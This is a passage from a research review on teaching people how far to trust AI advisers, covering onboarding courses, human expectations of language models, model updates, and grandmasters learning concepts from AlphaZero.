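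The course therefore tries to show how far each example applies. Participants first answer a question themselves or press a button to let the AI answer. They then see the correct answer, the AI's answer and which choice was better. Next, they see two more examples, one just inside the range where the first example applies and one just outside it, where the opposite choice is right. They also see ten words typical of the cases inside the range. Finally, they write a rule in their own words that they can consult later.

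### Half the participants drew the intended lesson

Mozannar and colleagues tested the course with questions about passages from Wikipedia. They removed a useful sentence from each passage to give people a reason to use the AI. They also simulated the AI, because a real model they had analysed made errors in only a few small areas, which would have made it hard to tell whether people had learned the right lesson. The simulated AI was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others.

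The study split 150 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk into three groups of 50. The first group took the course, which had nine examples. The second saw 18 examples chosen with LIME, which marks influential words, and wrote lessons for nine of them, but saw no contrasting examples. The third took no course, but only this group could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Everyone then faced 15 questions, and the AI was right about seven of them.

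The course was meant to teach lessons such as "the AI is bad at questions about plants". Of the 50 people who took it, 25 wrote lessons like this, compared with 14 of 50 in the LIME group (p = 0.02). Some of the others wrote rules that were too narrow or were about the wrong feature. After an example meant to show that the AI was bad at questions about films, one person concluded that it could not compare release dates.

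The scores below run from 0 to 100 and give partial credit for partly correct answers.

| Group | All questions | Questions people answered | Questions left to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 58.2 | 67.6 | 50.7 |
| LIME examples | 52.9 | 56.9 | 48.1 |
| No course, AI's answer visible | 57.6 | 57.6 | 57.8 |

The course group did no better overall than the group without a course. People who wrote accurate lessons scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the rest of the course group, but they may simply have been more attentive or better at the task.

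People who took the course scored higher on the questions they answered themselves, which Mozannar and colleagues interpret as a sign that they knew better when to rely on their own answers. The AI alone scored 46.7, almost exactly its share of right answers (7 out of 15), so someone who pressed the button at random would score about 47 on the questions left to the AI. The course group scored only slightly higher on those questions (last column). Even those with accurate lessons scored only 53.4, although their own notes were on the screen.

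By contrast, the method worked well with simulated learners. In a test with photographs, four examples raised the combined accuracy of a simulated person and a real classifier from 91.0% to 96.3%, out of a possible 97.9%. But in that test the program had been given the simulated person's abilities and rule of thumb. It had no such information in the experiment with people, so it could not tailor the teaching to them.

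### Describing the model's strengths in words

Half the participants had failed to work out the pattern, so the next version of the course stated it in words. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) first recorded when people relied on an AI before they had any training. A program then searched for groups of similar cases where people would do better to rely on the AI either more or less than they had.

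A language model described each group, using examples from inside and outside it. The program then searched for a case outside the group that fitted the description and a case inside that did not, and the language model revised the description. One group was pictures of empty highways at night. The first description left out the lack of traffic, and a picture of a busy city street helped the language model add it.

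In each lesson, participants judged one case, found out whether they and the AI were right, and then read the description and advice for that case's group. They later repeated the lessons they had got wrong. Mozannar and colleagues also tried showing the same advice as a recommendation whenever a new case belonged to one of the groups.

One task was to spot traffic lights in blurred pictures, with help from an object detector. The other was to answer questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, with help from GPT-3.5. Each condition had about 50 participants.

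| Condition | Traffic lights correct | MMLU questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI and recommendations | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Person with AI, after lessons, with recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

Lessons significantly helped people spot traffic lights (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests), but made no difference to their performance on the MMLU questions. Recommendations did not significantly help in either task, with or without lessons. On MMLU, people who had only the recommendations scored about five points lower than those who had neither recommendations nor lessons, though this difference was not significant after correction (p = 0.101). All participants received a card with the average accuracy of people and of the AI,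 so the study measured what lessons add to this basic information.

Mozannar and colleagues suggest that people could already tell from GPT-3.5's explanations when to be careful, because the explanations often included a statement that the question could not be answered. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) also had mixed results. Written descriptions of where an AI tended to fail helped people classify reviews and birds, but not satellite images.

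### What people expect after seeing one answer

Most people who use a chatbot never take a course on it and judge it by the answers they happen to see. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured how people generalise from such answers. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks.

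For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change whether people expected it to get the other right. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change people's expectations, and concentrated on those. BERT's predictions suggest that people revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer than after a right one (46% against 32%). Someone who sees a model fail an easy question may expect it to fail a hard one too, but learns little about the hard one if the model gets the easy one right.

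A more capable model can mislead people more. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Suppose a user has ten questions of each of the three types. The user sees the first model's limits and gives it only the arithmetic questions, all ten of which it answers correctly. After seeing the second model solve hard calculus problems, the user gives it all 30 questions, and it gets 20 right and ten wrong. The second model is at least as good on every question, but the user is worse off with it if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good.

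To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues compared eight of them using the score

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if not, and b is how likely people think a correct answer is. A larger α puts more weight on misplaced trust. When α is 1, the score suits a user who relies on the model if they think it is more than 50% likely to be right. When α is 99, it suits one who needs to be 99% sure. GPT-4 had the highest score for the 50% user (0.569) and the lowest for the 99% user (0.379).

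This is weaker evidence than the ranking suggests. The other models' scores for the cautious user were between 0.381 and 0.392, so GPT-4 was only slightly worse. The researchers also rescaled the scores so that making fewer mistakes overall did not improve a model's score. They used BERT's estimates of what people would believe, not the choices of people using these models. The result suggests that people were no better at doubting GPT-4 where it failed than at doubting weaker models where those models failed.

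Other studies help explain such misjudgements. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not. According to *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), Dreyfuss and Raux showed in an experiment that people also expect language models to struggle with what humans find hard, an assumption close to belief projection.

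More recent evidence on this assumption is mixed. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used language models' internal activity, recorded before they began to answer, to predict whether they would solve maths and coding problems. The problems that were difficult for a model differed systematically from those that people considered difficult. But in *SciPredict* (2026), language models predicted the results of scientific experiments more accurately when human experts rated those results as easier to predict. The experts' ratings were a better guide to the models' accuracy than the models' own confidence was.

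### Can people learn a language model's weak spots?

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the 2023 lessons about GPT-3.5 had failed. One possibility was that the model had no weak spots worth teaching. To check, they grouped questions by topic and calculated two numbers for each group:

coverage = wrong answers in the group / all the model's wrong answers,

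error ratio = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group.

For example, if 20 of a model's 100 mistakes are on questions about fractions, and it gets 30 other fraction questions right, fractions have a coverage of 20% and an error ratio of 0.67. Stringham and colleagues considered a group worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5.

Such groups did exist, but the better model had fewer. In a set of school maths problems covering 49 skills, GPT-3.5 had five groups, which contained 37.6% of its mistakes, while GPT-4o had one, which contained 11.2%. Someone who learned to recognise that one group perfectly would still have no warning of almost nine in ten of GPT-4o's mistakes, unless another way of grouping the problems revealed more patterns.

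The automatic descriptions were a bigger problem. Stringham and colleagues scored several methods from 1 to 5 on how well they recovered the known weak spots. The 2023 method never scored above 3.25, and a description that scores 3 often omits something essential. Giving GPT-4o the questions a model had got wrong and asking what they had in common generally worked better.

The earlier study had also measured learning by how many questions people answered correctly with the AI's help. But someone may realise that the AI is likely to be wrong without knowing the right answer. Stringham and colleagues instead asked 20 people whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions, taught them with the 2023 descriptions, and asked again. Eighteen became better at recognising when the AI would fail (p = 0.0009). However, their study had no comparison group and used the same questions both times.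 Most participants were doctoral researchers in language technology or their friends.

Accuracy also fell on some topics, which the average does not show. It rose from 13% to 87% for questions about general facts, but fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% for machine learning. People seem to have applied descriptions to questions that the descriptions did not fit, like the learner who extends a lesson about plants to musicians.

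### Learning from an adviser's record

People might also learn how reliable an adviser is by using it. The newest evidence comes from four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In most of the experiments, the adviser was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer.

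In a study by Jones and colleagues, people learned to tell good advisers from bad ones only if they found out the correct answer after each conversation. With this feedback, they followed advisers with a good record 67% of the time and advisers with a bad record 21% of the time. Without it, the figures were 38% and 48%, with no significant advantage for the good advisers.

Feedback did not always protect people. In the first experiment, which had 123 participants and used GPT-4.5, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of people in the final conversation. There were only two possible answers, so anyone who had recognised the pattern could have chosen the one the adviser did not recommend. The final question was the one each person had felt least sure about, from either those they had answered correctly or those they had answered incorrectly, which probably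 made them easier to persuade.

Trust generally began high and fell when people saw mistakes, rather than growing as the adviser gave good advice. People could tell roughly how often an adviser had been wrong, but not why. They thought a bad adviser was about as likely to be making honest mistakes as to have been instructed to mislead them.

These experiments taught people how far to trust an adviser in general, which is simpler than learning which topics it is good at. The results still suggest that a course needs to reveal the correct answers, as both onboarding courses did, because people may not discover an adviser's weaknesses by using it. People often ask about things they don't know, so they cannot easily check the reply.

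Researchers have seldom tested people under conditions where they could learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined 74 studies of people working with AI and found that only ten gave participants feedback by telling them the correct answers as they went along. They compared how well a person and an AI did together with how well the better of the two did alone. When people received explanations from the AI but no feedback, the pair did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. With explanations and feedback, the pair did better by 0.30, although this estimate was uncertain enough that there may have been no benefit. None of the studies compared people who received feedback with people who did not, so other differences between the studies may account for the pattern.

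Explanations may also make people more confident without making them much more accurate. In Hong and Roth's experiment, people predicted a language model's answers. The model's explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

### When the model changes

A lesson about one version of a model may be false for the next. In the school maths problems, GPT-3.5 had five weak spots worth teaching and GPT-4o had only one, so at least four of the warnings would be out of date for someone who switched to GPT-4o, and following them would mean missing some useful help. It is more dangerous if the new version makes mistakes in an area where people have learned to trust the old one.

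*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) argues that updates should therefore remain compatible with what users expect. Suppose an assistant gets 80 out of 100 questions right, and its user has learned to answer the other 20 alone, getting 12 of them right. Together they score 92. An update raises the assistant's score to 90, but its ten mistakes are now all among the 80 questions the user leaves to it. If the user carries on as before, their joint score falls to 82.

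Users may not notice when the model behind an AI adviser changes. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, had people identify faces in historical photographs with one of two face-recognition models, without telling them which model they had or when it changed. People found the changes hard to detect. In a separate two-week study, ten regular users could switch between the models themselves, and they developed conflicting theories about how the two differed.

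Even people who know about an update may trust the new version too much. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites earlier evidence that users often trust a system just as much after an update makes it worse. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) points out that users may assume the latest version is better. It also describes evidence that people and AI together can perform substantially worse after an update, then recover as people learn how the new version behaves.

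None of these studies taught people about one version of a model and then tested them on the next, but a course would need revising whenever the model's weak spots changed. Stringham and colleagues therefore consider automatic discovery of weak spots essential, although it was the least reliable part of the courses they examined.

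## Chess grandmasters learning from AlphaZero

DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without any human games, and plays far better than any grandmaster. A course on an AI adviser teaches people when the adviser is likely to be wrong, but here the person is usually the one who is wrong and can learn from the program. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched the program for ideas that human players had missed and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. Their method finds ideas without naming them, so they taught with example positions and AlphaZero's continuations.

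In one of these positions, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack Black's weakened king. Most chess players would play Rxh5, capturing on h5 with a rook, according to Schut and colleagues. AlphaZero plays Qc1, which takes the queen out of the attack so that White can regroup on the other side of the board. This plan is slow and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the idea roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

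### Finding an idea that has no name

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. For any position, the search produces a preferred line of play and several worse ones. Schut and colleagues looked for something in the network's activity that distinguishes the preferred line from the others.

Each position along a line produces a long list of numbers, z, in a given layer of the network. A concept is a direction, v, which assigns a weight to each of these numbers. The weighted sum v · z measures how strongly the concept is present. To find a concept, the method solves

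minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

where z⁺ₜ comes from step t of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ from the same step of a worse one. ‖v‖₁ is the total size of the weights, and keeping it small sets most of them to zero.

Suppose a layer had only three numbers. At the first step they are (5, 2, 7) in the preferred line and (5, 3, 4) in the worse one. At the second step they are (6, 2, 8) and (7, 1, 5). Only the third number is higher in the preferred line both times, so a direction that uses this number alone separates the two lines.

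One layer that Schut and colleagues studied has 16,384 numbers, so many directions could separate a single pair of lines by chance. They narrowed the choice by adding worse lines that branch off the preferred one at later moves. They also reversed the inequality in some searches, because a good plan may work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. To find advanced ideas, they started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, chose different moves.

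### Can another network learn it?

A direction found in this way may fit only one position, or may represent something every chess player knows. Schut and colleagues therefore applied two filters. The first kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples.

The examples were prototypes of the concept. The researchers found them by running AlphaZero's search on many positions and keeping those where the same direction separated the preferred line from a worse one at every step. The Qc1 position is one of these prototypes.

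The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that could play chess but had not learned the concept. Schut and colleagues used the latest version that chose the same best move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the concept's prototypes. They trained it to imitate the finished program's choices on some prototypes, then tested it on others. Only the student learned, whereas in the second step of Milli and colleagues' method only the teacher did.

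Any lesson from a stronger player might help a weaker one, so other students learned from random positions in AlphaZero's games, also labelled with the finished program's moves. They improved much less than the students taught with prototypes. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student could play such positions as well as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 further rounds of self-play training.

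Students taught with prototypes also improved more on random positions than students taught with random positions did. The prototypes may therefore have been better training material in general, as well as examples of a particular concept. Schut and colleagues report that this filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

The student network in effect stood in for the human learner. But it had the same design as the teacher and learned by small adjustments to its weights, so it might learn concepts that a person could not, or fail to learn ones that a grandmaster would find easy.

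### Is it new to people?

The second filter compared AlphaZero's games with those of human grandmasters. Schut and colleagues ran positions from both through AlphaZero's network and extracted the main patterns of activity from each set. They then measured how well a combination of the first k patterns could reproduce a concept:

novelty(v) = error with human patterns − error with AlphaZero's patterns,

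where the error is the squared distance between v and the closest combination.

For example, a concept might be the direction (0.6, 0.8), while the main pattern is (1, 0) in human games and (0, 1) in AlphaZero's. The human pattern can match the concept only as far as (0.6, 0), leaving an error of 0.8², or 0.64. AlphaZero's pattern leaves an error of 0.6², or 0.36. The difference, 0.28, is the novelty score, and it is positive because AlphaZero's games fit the concept better. A concept passed only if its score was positive for every k the researchers tried.

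This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

The novelty score is indirect evidence that people don't know an idea, because it reflects the games grandmasters have played, as represented in AlphaZero's network. A grandmaster may understand a plan that seldom arises in human games. AlphaZero's games also had much in common with human games, producing 8,269 independent patterns in one layer of the network, compared with 7,857 for human games.

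### Four players, before and after

The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set. The study had three phases:

1. The player tried to solve four puzzles for each concept.
2. The player studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations.
3. The player tried to solve new puzzles for the same concepts.

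Schut and colleagues assigned the puzzles to the first and third phases at random. They never told the players which puzzles belonged to the same concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

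The players also wrote down their thoughts. They called the ideas "clever" and "very nice", and described some moves as "something new" or "not natural". One found a position "very complicated".

For one concept, a player went from solving none of the four puzzles to solving two. In one of the first four, this player had moved a bishop to e3, a sensible developing move. AlphaZero first attacks with the bishop from g5, which provokes Black to advance a pawn to h6, and then retreats the bishop to e3. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is normally a poor trade. White is better here because the pawn's advance has exposed Black's king, and would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

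Another puzzle for the same concept involves a quiet queen move that prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues admit that it is not clear exactly what the two positions have in common. They measured how the concept relates to ideas that already have names and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces, but these links give only a rough idea of the concept.

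### What else could explain the improvement?

The grandmasters had no comparison group. The control with random positions applied only to the student networks, so the study doesn't show how well the grandmasters would have done in the third phase without studying AlphaZero's continuations, or after studying its play in unrelated positions. The new puzzles may have been easier by chance. If the players had learned nothing and the two sets were equally hard on average, all four would improve by luck up to one time in 16.

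On average, players solved 0.85 more puzzles per concept after the lesson. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 and call the improvement statistically significant, but that error seems too small. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. If scores changed by whole puzzles, this pattern and the 0.85 average imply a standard error of at least about 0.32. The average improvement could still be significant with an error of that size, but the count of eight rises against two falls is not (p = 0.11).

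The players may also have learned a lesson much more general than the concepts, which is to distrust their first idea and look for something stranger. They had missed three-quarters of the first puzzles, so they could see in the second phase that the natural move was usually wrong. Schut and colleagues accept that this lesson could explain part of the improvement on the new puzzles. They argue that it would change these players' approach less than a weaker player's, because players at this level always look for surprising moves. That is plausible, but the study cannot confirm it.

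Two changes to the design would help separate these explanations. Some players could study one concept and take the test on another, since a general taste for strange moves would help with both. The test could also include positions where the natural move is best, because players who had learned only to distrust natural moves would get these wrong. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim and colleagues suggest a more direct test of a superhuman chess concept, in which people predict the concept's value in new positions. AlphaZero's network could supply the correct answers.

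Comparison groups are easier to arrange with less exceptional players. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes an experiment on two basic tactics, forks and pins. All participants saw recommended moves, but some received useful explanations, some placebo explanations and others none. They then took a test without help.

Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept, mainly because it had only four participants, and recommend a larger one. They also note that some concepts may be harder to teach than others, that players may overthink a puzzle, and that more time might have led to deeper understanding. They suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero, since its replies would show them why their plan fails.

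Other researchers could repeat the test with players, since the puzzles are public. Repeating the search for concepts would require another program, such as the open-source Leela Chess Zero, because AlphaZero's code and games have not been released.

The study mainly concerns facts about chess, although its score resembles fidelity. The grandmasters were trying to find the best move, and AlphaZero's choice counted as correct because it plays much better than they do. Their results give little evidence about whether they could predict AlphaZero's moves in ordinary positions or recognise the rare positions where it errs.

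### Do written explanations help?

The grandmasters had to work out for themselves what the examples had in common. A written explanation might have made this easier. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, September 2025) tested whether explanations written by language models help people learn a strategy that a machine has learned.

The title comes from a distinction the computer scientist Donald Michie made in 1988. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains that a weak learning system only improves its own predictions, while a strong one also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong system can teach people what it has learned, which researchers can confirm only by testing those people.

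In Ai and colleagues' task, exactly one gate in an electrical circuit is faulty, and the learner must choose the first test to run. The best test splits the gates that could be faulty as evenly as possible. With eight such gates, a test that divides them four and four provides one bit of information, while one that divides them one and seven provides 0.54 bits on average. Participants scored 1 for the most informative test available and proportionally less for others.

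A program learned this strategy from example circuits and expressed it as logical rules. Several language models then translated the rules into plain English explanations, which other models rated. The researchers checked the highest-rated explanations for mistakes, then chose one for each of three practice tasks.

They recruited 150 people through Prolific and excluded six who were unusually slow. Everyone did the practice tasks and received feedback on their answers. Forty people had no further help, 62 also read the language models' explanations, and 42 read short explanations by experts. The two groups with explanations also saw highlights in the feedback. The test had 15 problems, divided equally between circuits, blocked water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list, all of which can be solved with the same strategy.

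The groups did not differ significantly on circuits (p = 0.32), pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41). The language models' explanations therefore gave no detectable advantage over practice alone, though a small advantage could go undetected in groups of this size.

The expert explanations did seem to help some people. Among the 56 participants who did well on their first problem, those who read the experts' explanations scored higher on circuits than those who only practised (p = 0.046) or who read the language models' explanations (p = 0.038). Ai and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, so it needs confirmation in a new study.

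Length may explain the difference. For the last practice task, the experts' advice was essentially to choose the test that produces the most balanced groups. The language model's version introduced four named tools, including a "Circuit Divider" and an "Optimal Test Finder", and gave five steps for using them. The language models used as judges preferred explanations like this to the shorter templates that had successfully taught people in earlier studies. They also gave some good ratings to an explanation of a wrong method. Their ratings were evidently a poor guide to what would help people learn.

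All three groups learned from examples with feedback, so these results show only that the extra text added nothing measurable, not that examples are a poor way to teach. The explanations came from DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are far behind the best models of late 2026, so newer models might do better. Many people already know the strategy of dividing the possibilities in half, and explaining an idea that no human has put into words may be much harder.

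### Chess ideas in words

Researchers have since extended the chess work, but much of the new work doesn't measure what players learn. Some of it looks for concepts in other chess programs. Before the grandmaster study appeared in its final form, *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) had also compared pairs of lines to find concepts behind a program's plans. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) looked for human concepts, such as control of the centre, in a network that plays at grandmaster level. It detected them with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers but only 50–65% in the deeper ones. This suggests that the network's later calculations are harder to describe in terms that players already use.

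Lomasov and colleagues also note that the AlphaZero study covered only standard chess. When they tested their network on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting places, its playing strength fell closer to an amateur's. A concept that works in familiar positions may therefore fail in unfamiliar ones.

Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, tried to put into words the ideas behind the moves of Stockfish, currently the strongest chess program. They asked language models to explain why one move was better than another. Each explanation had to contain a motif, which is a feature that a short program could check for in any position, such as a dangerous passed pawn.

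A useful motif should be present in positions that follow from the better move and absent from both those that follow from the worse move and "nearby negatives", in which the player starts with the better move but later throws away the advantage. The motif's score is the lowest of its success rates on the three groups. If it is present in seven of eight good positions, and absent from six of eight bad ones and two of eight nearby negatives, it scores 25%. This scoring penalises explanations that merely describe the board. For example, "Black has a pawn on d6" separated one set of good and bad positions but was also true of a nearby negative.

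When Press and Golubev asked eight leading models for motifs directly, the average scores were between 3% and 17%. Their method, BinProp, has a model propose motifs one at a time and keeps those that occur more often in winning positions than in losing ones, provided they don't overlap too much with motifs it has already kept. It then picks the motifs that best fit the move being explained. This raised the scores to between 17% and 30%. Claude Fable 5 improved the most, from 3.1% to 29.6%.

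BinProp doesn't need access to a chess program's internal activity, and its motifs are explicit rules, unlike the directions found in AlphaZero. But Press and Golubev acknowledge that a motif can predict which positions are good without being what led the program to choose the move.

Fifteen titled players compared BinProp's explanations with those from simple requests and preferred BinProp's 60% of the time. The 95% confidence interval, 48.5% to 70.9%, includes 50%, so the players may have had no real preference. Nobody tested whether the explanations improved the players' chess. Ai and colleagues' experiment shows why even highly rated explanations need such a test.

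*Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) describes a test in which each participant attempts 30 chess puzzles, ten with no advice, ten with a strategy written by a person and ten with one written by a language model. The test has three versions, and each puzzle appears under a different condition in each. The strategy stays on the screen during each puzzle, so the test measures whether people can follow advice, not whether they learn something they can use in a new position.

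Another approach is to choose examples using records of how people learn. *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used 1.5 billion records of people solving puzzles to estimate how much each puzzle teaches. In the AlphaZero study, the evidence that a concept was teachable came instead from an earlier version of the program. The puzzle researchers, who worked with the website Chess.com, have not yet directly tested whether their selection helps people improve.
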